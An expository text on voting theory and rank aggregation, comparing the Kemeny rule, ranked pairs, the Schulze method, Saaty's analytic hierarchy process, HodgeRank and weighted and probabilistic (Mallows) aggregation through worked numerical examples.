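Here *a* beats *b* by 40–15, *b* beats *c* by 60–40 and *c* beats *a* by 55–33. The graph is a cycle with weights of 25 on the arc from *a* to *b*, 20 on the arc from *b* to *c* and 22 on the arc from *c* to *a*.

Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, splits the Kemeny cost of a ranking r into a part that no ranking can avoid and a part that depends on r:

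$$\text{cost}(r)=\sum_{\{x,y\}}\min\big(N(x,y),N(y,x)\big)+\sum_{\text{arcs } y\to x \text{ with } x \text{ above } y \text{ in } r}\big(N(y,x)-N(x,y)\big)$$

The first sum is the same for every ranking, because it adds the smaller side of each tally, here 15 + 40 + 33 = 88. The second adds the margin of each majority preference that r reverses.

| Ranking | Majority it overrides | Extra cost | Total cost |
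|---|---|---|---|
| *c a b* | *b* over *c* | 20 | 108 |
| *a b c* | *c* over *a* | 22 | 110 |
| *b c a* | *a* over *b* | 25 | 113 |

The other three rankings override two majorities each and cost at least 130, so the Kemeny ranking is *c a b*.

The Kemeny rule thus amounts to removing the lightest set of arcs that breaks every cycle, known in computer science as a *minimum feedback arc set*. Removing arcs is equivalent to reversing them here, as *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (2026) explains. Once no cycles remain, the alternatives can be ranked in an order that respects every remaining arc. Only removed arcs can point the wrong way in that ranking, so the arcs it reverses weigh no more in total than the removed arcs. Finding the lightest set is hard in large graphs, as the later section on computation discusses.

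Complete rankings can produce almost any graph of this kind. Two additional judges can raise the margin of x over y by 2 without changing any other margin. One ranks x, then y, then everything else, and the other ranks everything else in reverse order, then x, then y. They agree on x over y and cancel out on every other pair. With complete rankings, the margins must be all odd or all even, since every judge votes on every pair. Partial lists remove that restriction, because a judge who reports only x over y adds 1 to a single margin.

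An importance weight on a pair multiplies the weight of its arc. In the example, multiplying the margin of *b* over *c* by anything above 1.1 makes *c* over *a* the lightest arc and changes the consensus to *a b c*. An infinite weight turns the preference into a fixed constraint. Phung and Hamel (2026), in *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem*, intend such constraints for laboratory rankings, where experts may learn after the experiments that one step in a metabolic sequence must precede another. Adding the constraint avoids repeating the experiments. The constraints hold whatever the judges prefer, so the result may fit the judges' preferences less well than the unconstrained consensus. In the example, requiring *b* above *c* raises the cost from 108 to 110.

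### Margins or winning votes

The Kemeny rule always weighs a majority by its margin, because reversing the order of two alternatives changes that pair's disagreement with the votes by the margin. Other rules that respect pairwise majorities need a separate choice of how to measure a majority's strength.

*Ranked pairs* takes the majorities from strongest to weakest and keeps each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already kept. The *Schulze method*, which Markus Schulze proposed in 1997, compares chains of majorities. A chain is as strong as its weakest majority, and x finishes above y if the strongest chain from x to y is stronger than the strongest chain from y to x. According to *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze 2018, since updated), more than 200 organisations with over four million members were using the method in October 2026.

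Schulze lists four ways to measure a majority's strength. For the 100 judges, they give the following values.

| Majority | Tally | Margin | Ratio | Winning votes | Losing votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* over *b* | 40–15 | 25 | 2.67 | 40 | 15 |
| *b* over *c* | 60–40 | 20 | 1.50 | 60 | 40 |
| *c* over *a* | 55–33 | 22 | 1.67 | 55 | 33 |
| Weakest | | *b* over *c* | *b* over *c* | *a* over *b* | *b* over *c* |

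Under losing votes, a majority is weak if many judges oppose it. Under margins, ranked pairs keeps *a* over *b* and *c* over *a* and discards *b* over *c*, which gives *c a b*. Under winning votes, it keeps *b* over *c* and *c* over *a* and discards *a* over *b*, which gives *b c a*. The Schulze method gives the same two rankings, because both methods discard the weakest majority in a cycle of three. The two rankings differ only because the weakest majority is *b* over *c* under margins and *a* over *b* under winning votes.

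The four measures can disagree only if some judges tie or omit alternatives. In the example, 45 judges did not compare *a* with *b*, so *a* gets only 40 winning votes, although its victory is the most one-sided of the three.

In larger graphs, even a rule that uses margins can differ from Kemeny's. Suppose the margins are 5 for *a* over *b*, 9 for *b* over each of *c* and *d*, 3 for each of *c* and *d* over *a*, and 1 for *c* over *d*. Ranked pairs discards the two majorities of 3 and returns *a b c d*. The Schulze method also puts *a* first and *b* second, but it ties *c* with *d*. Kemeny's rule discards the majority of 5, because 5 is less than 3 + 3, and returns *b c d a*. The results differ because Kemeny's rule adds majorities together, while ranked pairs and the Schulze method only compare individual majorities.

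### The case for each measure

One argument for winning votes is that it limits how many judges a ranking overrules on any one pair. The ranking *c a b* goes against 60 of the 100 judges on *b* and *c*, while *b c a* never goes against more than 40 on any pair. The counterargument is that the judges on the other side should count too. Placing *c* above *b* goes against 60 judges and agrees with 40, a difference of 20, while placing *b* above *a* goes against 40 and agrees with only 15, a difference of 25.

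Another argument starts from Douglas Woodall's *plurality criterion*, which says that if more judges put x first than list y at all, y should not win. Suppose nine judges list only *a*, eight list *b c* and five list only *c*, with listed alternatives ranked above unlisted ones. Then *a* beats *b* by 9–8, *b* beats *c* by 8–5 and *c* beats *a* by 13–9. Under margins, the weakest majority is *a* over *b*, so *b* wins, although only eight judges list *b* and nine put *a* first. Under winning votes, *c* wins. Schulze shows that his method always meets the criterion with winning votes. A supporter of margins can answer that *b* comes closest to beating everyone. To do so, *b* would need two more judges who put it first, while *c* would need four and *a* would need five.

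A further, modest argument for winning votes is that strategic voters less often need to rank another alternative above their favourite. The web essay *"Winning votes" versus "margins"* gives an example with 20 voters, of whom nine rank *b c a*, six rank *c a b* and five rank *a b c*. The weakest majority is *a* over *b*, by 11–9, so *b* wins. The six whose favourite is *c* rank *b* last, and they can elect *a* by moving *a* above *c*. With winning votes, they need only tie *a* with *c* at the top, because the majority of *c* over *a* then shrinks from 15–5 to 9–5 and becomes the weakest. By margins, *a* over *b* remains the weakest after the tie, so *b* still wins. In a random model with three candidates, the essay reports that demoting a favourite was the only strategy that worked in 74% of cycles with margins and 67% with winning votes.

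The same essay includes an example by Juho Laatu against winning votes. A thousand voters list *a b* and a thousand list *c d*. One more voter, who lists *d b*, makes *d* the winner. That voter gives *d* a majority of 1001–1000 over both *a* and *b*, and gives *b* the same majority over *c*. *d* loses only to *c*, by 1000–1, which counts as a weaker defeat than 1001–1000 under winning votes. With margins, *d* would need just over 500 such votes to win.

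Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2025), in *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins*, offer a more general defence of margins. Their main axiom, *Preferential Equality*, says that if two judges both rank x immediately above y, swapping x and y in one judge's ranking must have the same effect on the result as swapping them in the other's. They prove that, for complete rankings, a rule depends only on margins exactly when it satisfies this axiom and a second one, that adding two judges with opposite rankings does not change the result. They extend this to ballots with ties by using a stronger form of Preferential Equality that covers ties and assuming that replacing every judge with the same number of identical copies does not change the result.

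When lists are partial, opposite votes need not cancel under winning votes. If 32 judges who know only *a* and *b* join the 100, and 16 prefer each, every margin stays the same, but the tally of *a* over *b* rises from 40–15 to 56–31. The weakest majority by winning votes is now *c* over *a*, and the ranking changes from *b c a* to *a b c*. Margins treat a judge who does not compare a pair as giving half a vote to each side.

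Ding and colleagues also point to *Minimax*, the rule that elects the alternative whose worst defeat is weakest. Minimax satisfies *Positive Involvement* with margins but not with winning votes. Positive Involvement requires that a winner still win after one more judge ranks it first. Suppose three judges list only *c*, three rank *b a c*, and one ranks *a c b*. Then *b* beats *a* by 3–1, *a* beats *c* by 4–3, and *c* beats *b* by 4–3. The worst defeat of *a* has the fewest winning votes, so *a* wins. If an eighth judge ranks *a b c*, then *b* ties *c* 4–4 and has no defeat left, so *b* wins instead, even though the new judge ranks *a* first.

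The choice rarely matters in practice, since all these rules elect a Condorcet winner if there is one. Ding and colleagues compared the two versions of Minimax in elections without one. Of 22,477 polls from the online voting service CIVS, 6,050 had no Condorcet winner, and the versions chose different winners in about 9% of those. Among the political elections in two databases, with 364 and 458 contests, only three had no Condorcet winner, but the versions differed in two of the three. In the 2007 council election for the Govan ward of Glasgow, for example, Dornan wins under margins and Flanagan wins under winning votes.

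Margins are clearly better when judges never saw some of the alternatives. Under winning votes, a 60–59 result counts as stronger than a 59–0 result, so a pair gains weight from being widely compared even if the comparisons were inconclusive. When voters leave candidates off a ballot on purpose, the plurality criterion is a serious reason to prefer winning votes, though it must be weighed against the odd behaviour in the examples with one extra voter. CIVS uses margins for one of its own methods, and its *The Marquis de Condorcet* describes a version of Minimax that orders defeats by margin, then by ratio if the margins are equal.

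### Saying how much better

So far every judge has only named the better alternative of a pair. In 1985, Wade Cook and Moshe Kress proposed *intensity rankings*, in which a judge places the alternatives on a scale with more places than alternatives and can leave places empty. A judge who puts *a* in place 1, *b* in place 4 and *c* in place 5 prefers *a* to *b* by three places and *b* to *c* by one. The distance between two such rankings is the sum, over all pairs of alternatives, of the absolute difference between the gaps the two rankings give the pair. The consensus is the ranking with the smallest total distance to the judges' rankings.

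Suppose two other judges put *b*, *a* and *c* in places 1, 2 and 3. The stated gaps of *a* over *b* are then 3, −1 and −1. Absolute differences favour the median, −1. The median also matches the two agreeing judges on the other pairs, so the consensus is their ranking, *b a c*. Squared differences would favour the mean, 1/3, and put *a* first. One judge with a strong opinion can therefore outweigh two with mild ones under squared differences but not under absolute differences. Which is better depends on whether the panel trusts the stated gaps.

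There is good reason to distrust intensities, because a judge who spreads the alternatives widely can influence an average more than one who keeps them close, and a gap of three places may not mean the same to both. Rules that use intensities also violate Preferential Equality by design. Ding and colleagues accept that a rule could reasonably do so if its designer knew that some preferences were systematically stronger than others, but without such information they regard equal treatment as the fair default.

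### Ratios and priorities

Thomas Saaty's *analytic hierarchy process*, a decision method from the 1970s, uses ratios instead of gaps. For each pair, the judge says how many times better one alternative is than the other, usually on a scale from 1 to 9. The answers form a *reciprocal matrix*, so if *a* is 4 times as good as *b*, the entry for *a* against *b* is 4 and the entry for *b* against *a* is 1/4. The method then looks for *priorities*, positive numbers $w_x$ whose ratios $w_x/w_y$ match the entries $a_{xy}$.

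An exact match exists only if the answers are consistent, so that $a_{xy}\,a_{yz}=a_{xz}$ for every three alternatives. Saaty's solution for other cases is the *principal eigenvector*, the set of priorities that satisfies

$$\sum_y a_{xy}\,w_y=\lambda\,w_x \quad\text{for every } x,$$

with the largest possible λ. If there are n alternatives, λ equals n for consistent answers and is larger otherwise, so the excess measures the inconsistency. A simpler method multiplies the entries in each row and takes the n-th root, which gives the geometric mean.

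Suppose a judge rates *a* 4 times as good as *b*, *b* 4 times as good as *c*, and *c* twice as good as *a*. The row products are 2 for *a*, 1 for *b* and 1/2 for *c*, and their cube roots are 1.26, 1 and 0.79. Dividing each root by their sum gives priorities of 41%, 33% and 26%. The eigenvector gives the same priorities, as it always does for three alternatives, with λ = 4.49. This is so far above 3 that the ratings are less consistent than an average matrix filled at random, and Saaty would have asked the judge to reconsider.

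With four or more alternatives, the eigenvector and geometric-mean methods can give different results. Charles Johnson, William Beine and Theodore Wang showed in 1979 that reversing every answer, so that each "better" becomes "worse", does not always reverse the eigenvector ranking. It always reverses the geometric-mean ranking, which is an argument for using this simpler method.

A judge need not fill in the whole matrix. Patrick Harker proposed in 1987 to replace each missing entry $a_{xy}$ by the unknown ratio $w_x/w_y$. That entry then contributes $w_x$ to the sum for x in the equation above, so it is enough to write zero for each missing entry in row x and add 1 to the diagonal entry of x for each one. The method works whenever a chain of comparisons connects every two alternatives. For example, if *a* is twice as good as *b*, *b* is three times as good as *c*, and nobody has compared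 *a* with *c*, the priorities are in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1. But no second chain connects *a* to *c* here, so an error in either comparison would go undetected.

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) point out in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* that exchange rates also form a reciprocal matrix, with gaps for goods that do not trade directly. The matrix is consistent when nobody can profit by trading in a circle, and the priorities then correspond to prices in a common currency.

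### The rank-reversal objection

Valerie Belton and Tony Gear raised the best-known objection to Saaty's method in 1983, when they showed that adding a copy of an existing alternative can change which alternative ranks first. For example, suppose price and comfort have equal weight, *b* is 4 times as good as *a* on price, and *a* is 3 times as good as *b* on comfort. The original method scales the priorities on each criterion to sum to 1, then averages them across the criteria.

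| | Price | Comfort | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, two alternatives | 0.200 | 0.750 | 0.475 |
| *b*, two alternatives | 0.800 | 0.250 | 0.525 |
| *a*, with a copy of *b* added | 0.111 | 0.600 | 0.356 |
| *b*, with a copy of *b* added | 0.444 | 0.200 | 0.322 |

At first *b* leads, but *a* leads once the copy is added, although no comparison between *a* and *b* has changed. The copy takes a share of the total on each criterion, and *b*'s largest loss is on price, where it was strongest.

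One remedy is to divide by the best alternative's priority instead of the sum. Then *a* scores 1/4 on price and 1 on comfort, while *b* scores 1 and 1/3, so *b* leads by 0.667 to 0.625 with or without the copy. Saaty adopted this version as an option, but Evangelos Triantaphyllou and Stuart Mann showed in 1989 that replacing a losing alternative with a worse one can still change the winner. Another remedy is to multiply priorities across criteria instead of adding them. The ratio of *a* to *b* is then $\sqrt{1/4\times 3}=0.87$, and a third alternative cannot change it as long as the ratios on each criterion stay the same.

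Saaty replied that a reversal can be reasonable, because a rare quality loses value when copies of it appear. That may be true of a hat that someone buys to look different. It is a poor defence when choosing a supplier, because a second supplier with identical terms gives no new information about the first. A method for such decisions should not let copies affect the ranking, and the simplest way to prevent that is to multiply the priorities. Rank-based methods have a similar problem, since Borda's ranking of *a* and *b* can also depend on a third alternative.

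### Keeping intensity and evidence apart

Taking logarithms turns ratios into differences. To base 2, the judge's answers of 4, 4 and 2 become a lead of 2 for *a* over *b*, 2 for *b* over *c* and 1 for *c* over *a*. Jiang and colleagues' method, now known as *HodgeRank*, finds scores whose differences come as close as possible to such leads:

$$\min_{s}\ \sum_{\{x,y\}} w_{xy}\,\big(s_x-s_y-Y_{xy}\big)^2$$

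$Y_{xy}$ is the average stated lead of x over y, and measures the intensity of preference. The weight $w_{xy}$ measures the amount of evidence, and is normally the number of judges who compared the pair. A pair that nobody compared has weight 0 and drops out of the sum, so missing comparisons need no special treatment.

No scores can match all three leads, because the leads around the loop from *a* to *b* to *c* and back to *a* add up to 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, while the differences between scores around any loop add up to 0. The best fit spreads this error of 5 over the three comparisons in inverse proportion to their weights. With equal weights, each comparison has an error of 5/3. If the lead of *c* over *a* has weight 10 and the others have weight 1, its error is only 0.24 and each of the others has an error of 2.38.

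| Comparison | Stated lead | Fitted, equal weights | Fitted, weight 10 on *c* over *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* over *b* | 2 | 0.33 | −0.38 |
| *b* over *c* | 2 | 0.33 | −0.38 |
| *c* over *a* | 1 | −0.67 | 0.76 |
| Ranking | | *a b c* | *c b a* |

Equal weights reproduce the ranking by geometric means. As the weight on the last comparison rises, the three scores move closer together, tie when the weight reaches 2, and then separate in reverse order. The reversed ranking contradicts two of the three comparisons. The Kemeny rule would never return it in this example. With weights of 1, 1 and 10 on the arcs, it would discard only one of the lighter arcs and choose *c a b* or *b c a*. Least squares puts *b* in the middle because *b* trails *a* by as much as it leads *c*, so the two comparisons have equal and opposite effects on its score.

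The leftover error indicates how far a ranking can be trusted, and Jiang and colleagues call it a "certificate of reliability". With equal weights, the squares of the stated leads sum to 9 and the squares of the fitted leads to 0.67, so the ranking *a b c* accounts for only 7% of the total.

The same check can be applied to the 100 judges by counting each vote as a lead of 1 for the preferred alternative. The average leads are 25/55 for *a* over *b*, 20/100 for *b* over *c* and 22/88 for *c* over *a*, with weights of 55, 100 and 88. Least squares returns *a c b*, which the cycle-breaking rule did not choose with either margins or winning votes, and the fit accounts for less than 1% of the data. How a majority is measured decides the winner, but these judges' votes provide hardly any basis for a ranking.

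Jiang and colleagues also separate the error into two parts. The *curl* comes from loops of three alternatives, and the *harmonic* part comes from longer loops that cannot be broken down into triangles of compared alternatives, as when six teams are arranged in a circle and each plays only its two neighbours. If the error is mostly curl, the ranking may be unreliable for alternatives ranked close together but sound for those ranked far apart. In their example, gourmets' combined preferences may form a loop among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, yet nearly all of them may prefer the second group to the first.

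The method is much easier to compute than Kemeny's because it only requires solving linear equations. But it relies on averages, which one extreme answer can shift. Jiang and colleagues therefore also study a version with absolute errors, which is more robust for the same reason that Cook and Kress's distance is.

### Who the opponents were

Counting wins is fair when every alternative faces the same opponents, which complete data guarantee but sparse comparisons do not. Chebotarev and Shamis, in *From Incomplete Preferences to Ranking via Optimization*, give an example with two judges. One prefers both *b* and *d* to *e* and knows nothing about *a*. The other prefers *a* to *d* and knows nothing about the rest.

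Wins minus losses is 1 for *a* and *b*, 0 for *d* and −2 for *e*. But *a* has a better record than *b*, because *a* beat *d*, which beat *e*, while *b* beat only *e*, the weakest of the four. The Kemeny rule does not decide between *a* and *b*, because *a b d e*, *b a d e* and *a d b e* all tie with no disagreements with the judges. Of these, only *a b d e* satisfies self-consistent monotonicity, the axiom that rewards good results against strong opponents.

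Least squares does use the strength of opponents, and it puts *a* first, one point above *b*. It also ties *b* with *d*, since each scores one point more than *e*. This breaks the axiom, because *d* has the same win as *b* and also a loss. The method treats each win as a win by exactly one point, so the loss to *a* implies only that *a* is one point better than *d*. The data contain no such margin when judges report only which alternative is better.

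Pavel Chebotarev's *generalized row sum* method avoids the mistake. If $r_{xy}$ is 1 when x wins a comparison and −1 when it loses, the score of x solves

$$s_x=\sum_{\text{comparisons of } x}\Big(r_{xy}+\varepsilon\,\big(s_y-s_x+r_{xy}\,mn\big)\Big)$$

where m is the number of judges, n the number of alternatives and ε a number that the user chooses. The term $s_y-s_x$ raises the score for facing a strong opponent and lowers it for facing a weak one. If ε is 0, the score is wins minus losses, and as ε grows very large, the ranking approaches that of least squares.

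Between these extremes, Chebotarev and Shamis require ε to be at most 1/(m(n − 2)), which guarantees that a win never lowers an alternative's score and a loss never raises it. In the example, the limit is 1/4, which gives scores of 2.35 to *a*, 1.65 to *b*, −0.24 to *d* and −3.76 to *e*. The resulting ranking is the only one that satisfies the axiom. Chebotarev and Shamis prove that the method satisfies self-consistent monotonicity. On complete rankings, where every alternative has faced the same opposition, it reduces to the Borda rule.

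## Weights on decision-makers under majority-based rules

Methods that weight pairs can still treat every judge alike. Judges can also be given weights, as in a shareholder meeting, where each vote counts in proportion to the shares behind it. The *weighted Kemeny rule* does this for rankings by multiplying each judge's distance by that judge's weight.

A judge with an integer weight counts as that many judges with the same list, so a judge of weight 3 adds 3 to the tally of every pair the judge orders. Fractional weights can be scaled up to integers, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change which total is smallest. Weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 therefore give the same result as 20 voters, of whom 8, 7 and 5 submit the three rankings.

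If a weighted judge is replaced by copies of weight 1, the copies must all vote alike. Suppose a judge of weight 1 ranks *a b c* and a judge of weight 2 has not voted yet. The second judge's complete ranking will win every pair, so no cycle can arise. Two separate judges of weight 1 could instead submit *b c a* and *c a b* and create a cycle. Pini, Rossi and colleagues (2018) prove in *Dealing with Incomplete Agents' Preferences and an Uncertain Agenda* that replacing a weighted judge by copies leaves the majorities on the reported preferences unchanged, but they also point out that the copies can complete an unfinished ballot in more ways than the single judge can.

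### From 49% to 51%

Suppose one judge has a weight w above 1/2 and submits a complete ranking $r_1$. Compare $r_1$ with any other ranking r. On a pair that the two put in opposite order, r contradicts the heavy judge, which costs at least w, while $r_1$ contradicts at most all the other judges, which costs at most 1 − w. On every other pair the two rankings cost the same. Adding up the pairs gives

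$$\text{cost}(r)-\text{cost}(r_1)\ \ge\ (2w-1)\,d(r,r_1)$$

The right side is positive whenever r differs from $r_1$, so the heavy judge's ranking is the only Kemeny ranking, whatever the others submit. A weight of 51% therefore has the same effect as 100%. The proof also covers a group of judges who submit the same ranking and together hold more than half the weight.

Suppose a traveller sorts hotels by price, which gives *a b c*, and by guest rating, which gives *b c a*. With 51% of the weight on price, the weighted total of pairwise disagreements is 0.98 for *a b c*, 1.00 for the compromise *b a c*, and 1.02 for *b c a*, so *a b c* wins with the lowest total. With 49% on price, the totals for *a b c* and *b c a* swap. A shift of two percentage points therefore reverses the consensus on both disputed pairs, and the compromise is never the only winner at any weighting.

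Lederer and colleagues describe a user who ranks hotels with weights of 60% on price, 30% on reviews and 10% on location. The Kemeny rule sorts the hotels by price, ignoring the other two criteria. The researchers accept this behaviour in elections and in searches for a correct ranking, but say it disqualifies the rule for a booking website. A ranking with less than half the weight has no guaranteed influence on the result. For example, if a ranking has 49% of the weight and its reverse has 51%, the rule returns the reverse.

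Ranked pairs and the Schulze method have the same threshold, because a judge with more than half the weight determines every pairwise majority, and those majorities cannot form a cycle. The Borda rule does not have this threshold. If a judge with 51% of the weight ranks *a b c* and the other 49% is on *b c a*, then *b* wins with 1.49 points to 1.02 for *a*. A later section covers rules designed to avoid the threshold.

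### Weight without influence

Weights below one half can be just as misleading. If three judges have weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, any two of them outvote the third, so every pairwise majority is the same as under equal weights. When these majorities form no cycle, the Kemeny ranking follows them, so it is also the same as under equal weights. Three judges can rank three alternatives in 216 ways, and only 12 of these produce a cycle. If all 216 are equally likely, the weights have no effect on the Kemeny ranking in 94% of cases.

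The exact weights matter when the majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose the three judges submit *a b c* (0.40), *b c a* (0.35) and *c a b* (0.25). Then *a* beats *b* by 0.65–0.35, *b* beats *c* by 0.75–0.25, and *c* beats *a* by 0.60–0.40. For each ranking, the table shows the sum over all pairs of the weights of the judges who agree with it on that pair.

| Possible consensus | Support on its three pairs | Total |
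|---|---|---|
| *a b c* | 0.65 + 0.75 + 0.40 | 1.80 |
| *b c a* | 0.75 + 0.60 + 0.35 | 1.70 |
| *c a b* | 0.60 + 0.65 + 0.25 | 1.50 |
| *b a c* | 0.35 + 0.40 + 0.75 | 1.50 |
| *a c b* | 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.65 | 1.30 |
| *c b a* | 0.25 + 0.35 + 0.60 | 1.20 |

Each ranking's total and its weighted disagreement with the judges add up to 3, because each of the three pairs carries a total weight of 1. The Kemeny ranking is *a b c*, the list of the heaviest judge. In such a cycle each judge is the lone dissenter on one pair, so the weakest majority is the one that opposes the heaviest judge, and the rule overrides it. Weights of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 would have given the same ranking. The heaviest judge has no more influence than the others unless there is a cycle, in which case the Kemeny ranking is that judge's whole list.

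When four judges have weights of 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.10, any two heavy judges outvote the third heavy judge and the light one together by 0.60 to 0.40, so the light judge can never change a majority. But if the heavy judges submit *a b c*, *b c a* and *c a b*, their votes alone leave these three rankings tied, and the light judge's ranking wins if it is one of the three.

The size of a weight matters more when lists are partial. If the judge with weight 0.25 has never compared *a* with *c* and the other two disagree, the judge with 0.40 outweighs the one with 0.35, whereas equal weights would produce a tie.

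### A dominant judge with a short list

The proof of the 51% threshold assumes a complete list. Suppose the heaviest judge, with weight 0.55, lists only *a b*, while a judge with weight 0.25 ranks *d c b a* and one with weight 0.20 ranks *c d a b*.

| Pair | Unranked items missing | Unranked items last |
|---|---|---|
| *a* against *b* | 0.75–0.25 | 0.75–0.25 |
| *a* or *b* against *c* or *d* | 0–0.45 | 0.55–0.45 |
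| *c* against *d* | 0.20–0.25 | 0.20–0.25 |
| Consensus without ties | *d c a b* | *a b d c* |

The two light judges decide every pair that involves *c* or *d* if the heavy judge never saw either, but only the order of *c* and *d* if the heavy judge rejected both.

The last column holds under both the tied-last and open-tail conventions, which agree whenever the consensus has no ties. If the consensus may have ties, the light judges no longer decide even the last pair under tied last. Tying *c* and *d* adds a penalty of half a reversal for each light judge, 0.225 in all, while ordering them adds at least 0.275 for the heavy judge's tie alone. The consensus becomes *a b* {*c d*}, which is exactly the heavy judge's list. Under the open tail it remains *a b d c*.

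Treating unranked items as missing can overrule the heavy judge even on the one pair it compared. Let the judge with weight 0.55 list *a b* again, and let the remaining 0.45 rank *b c a*. The majorities are 0.55–0.45 for *a* over *b*, 0.45–0 for *b* over *c* and 0.45–0 for *c* over *a*. They form a cycle in which *a* over *b* has the smallest margin. The Kemeny ranking is *b c a*, with a weighted disagreement of 0.55 against 0.90 for the next best. The heavy judge is overruled because the others are unopposed on the other two pairs. Ranked pairs with winning votes would keep *a* above *b*, since 0.55 is the most support any side has. If unranked items are placed last instead, the heavy judge's list becomes *a b c*, which wins.

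A list may also be short because the judge has not finished it. In that case, Pini and colleagues require a majority of the total weight, including weight not yet committed. In their example, a judge of weight 1 ranks *a b c*, a judge of weight 2 has said only that *b* beats *a*, and another judge of weight 2 has ranked both *a* and *c* above *b*. The 3–2 majority for *a* over *b* is final. Both pairs with *c* are open, so *a* or *c* could still beat every rival, but *b* could not. The missing convention would already return *a c b*, placing *a* above *c* on a 1–0 vote.

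### Weights that measure reliability

Whether the threshold is a fault depends on how we interpret votes. In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2012) contrast two views. In the first, preferences are personal and voting is a way to reach a compromise. In the second, some alternatives are objectively better, each vote is a noisy estimate of the true order, and voting is a way to recover that order. Under the second view, a judge's weight should reflect how often the judge is right.

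Suppose judge i orders each pair correctly with probability $q_i$, independently of all other pairs and judges. Let T be the number of pairs and $d_i$ the Kendall distance between the judge's list and a possible true ranking r. If r is the truth, the judge got $T-d_i$ pairs right and $d_i$ wrong, which has probability

$$q_i^{\,T-d_i}\,(1-q_i)^{d_i}$$

Multiplying over the judges and taking logarithms gives

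$$\sum_i T\log q_i\;-\;\sum_i d_i\,\log\frac{q_i}{1-q_i}$$

The first sum is the same for every r, so the most likely true ranking minimizes the second sum. This is the weighted Kemeny ranking with weights $\log\big(q_i/(1-q_i)\big)$. If all judges are equally reliable, it is the ordinary Kemeny rule. Condorcet proposed this noise model in 1785 and solved it for two and three alternatives. Peyton Young solved the general case two centuries later. For two options, *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits the log-odds weight to Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush, who showed in 1982 that it gives the best possible decision rule.

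A judge with q = 0.9 gets a weight of 2.20, and one with q = 0.6 gets 0.41. Five of the weaker judges together have a weight of 2.03 and six have 2.43, so the strong judge outweighs five of them but not six. In terms of odds, the strong judge's vote makes its answer 9 times as likely as the opposite one, while five agreeing weak votes make theirs 1.5⁵ = 7.6 times as likely and six make it 11.4 times as likely. A judge who tosses a coin has weight 0. A judge who is wrong more often than right has a negative weight, so the rule reverses that judge's votes. Doubling a weight squares the odds, so a judge with twice the weight of one who is right 60% of the time is right about 69% of the time.

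Such weights can improve accuracy substantially even on a single pair. Suppose two judges have q = 0.9 and three have q = 0.6. An equal vote gets the pair right 87.7% of the time, less often than either strong judge alone. With log-odds weights, the two strong judges decide when they agree, and the majority of the weak judges decides when the strong judges split. This is right 92.7% of the time. The exact weights hardly matter here, since the weights in an example from *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021), 1/3 for each of two judges and 1/9 for each of three, produce the same decisions.

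On this reading the 51% threshold is reasonable. The strong judge facing five weak ones has 52% of the total weight, so the strong judge's list is the best single guess at the truth, better than a compromise. That guess may still be poor, because the strong judge has only a 54% chance of being right about a pair on which all five weak judges take the opposite view.

Only some majority rules can be justified as giving the most likely answer. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that no model with independent and equally reliable judges can justify a rule this way if the rule gives the same result for two groups of judges but a different result for the two groups together. This excludes ranked pairs. Like Kemeny's rule, it respects majorities between neighbours in the ranking, but Young and Levenglick prove that only Kemeny's rule does so while also giving consistent results when groups are combined.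 The Borda rule gives the most likely answer under a different noise model, so the argument for Kemeny's rule depends on Condorcet's assumption about the errors.

### Mallows's model and top-k lists

*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) points out that, under Condorcet's assumption, a judge who decides each pair separately can end up preferring *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*. With three alternatives, such a cycle occurs with probability q(1 − q), which is 9% for the strong judge and 24% for a weak one.

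Colin Mallows's model of 1957 allows only genuine rankings. The probability that judge i submits $r_i$ when the truth is r is

$$\Pr(r_i\mid r)=\frac{\varphi_i^{\,d(r_i,r)}}{Z(\varphi_i)}$$

where $\varphi_i$ lies between 0 and 1, and is smaller for a more reliable judge. The constant $Z(\varphi_i)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. As *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics* (2025) notes, it does not depend on r, because renaming the alternatives turns any true ranking into any other. The most likely truth again minimizes a weighted sum of distances, now with weights $-\log\varphi_i$. Setting $\varphi=(1-q)/q$ gives the same weight as before, and q is then the probability of ordering two neighbours in the true ranking correctly. Pairs further apart are easier. For q = 0.9 and three alternatives, the judge orders the best and the worst correctly 98% of the time.

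The result still holds for a judge who forms a complete ranking by Mallows's model but reports only the top k. The probability of the list is the sum of the probabilities of all its completions. Every completion contains the same disagreements on the pairs that the list orders, and the possible orders of the unlisted items add up to the same total whatever the true ranking is. The true ranking therefore affects the probability only through the number of disagreements on those pairs, which is the open-tail count. *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model* (2014) adds that items no judge listed finish below all the others in the most probable consensus, and that leaving them out beforehand does not change the order of the rest.

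Incomplete rankings are harder to handle. Suppose the judge with q = 0.9 has seen only *a* and *b* and prefers *a*. Under Mallows's model, this answer has probability 90% if the true ranking is *a b c* or *c a b*, and 98% if it is *a c b*, where the two items are further apart. The most likely true ranking is therefore *a c b*, although the judge never mentioned *c*. The Kemeny rule with missing items ties all three rankings, so it no longer gives the most likely answer under this model. It still does under Condorcet's model, where an unreported pair contributes nothing to the likelihood. Xia and Conitzer, in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach towards Aggregating Partial Orders*, keep the pairs independent and also let the model assign a probability to not comparing two alternatives. The resulting rules generalize both Kemeny's and Borda's.

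The problem is harder if the truth is itself only a top-k list, with no order among the remaining items. *Mallows Models for Top-k Lists* (Chierichetti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2018) defines the model directly on such lists, replacing the Kendall distance with a distance between top-k lists. The constant still doesn't depend on which items are in the true list, but it does depend on the list's length. The most likely list of a given length is therefore the one with the smallest total distance, but comparing lists of different lengths or estimating each judge's weight requires the constant. According to *Generalized Top-k Mallows Model for Ranked Choices* (Haddadan and Ahmadian, 2025), the constant has no simple formula, unlike the one for complete rankings. The paper's algorithm groups the possible lists by which of the true top-k items they contain, and there can be $2^k$ such groups.

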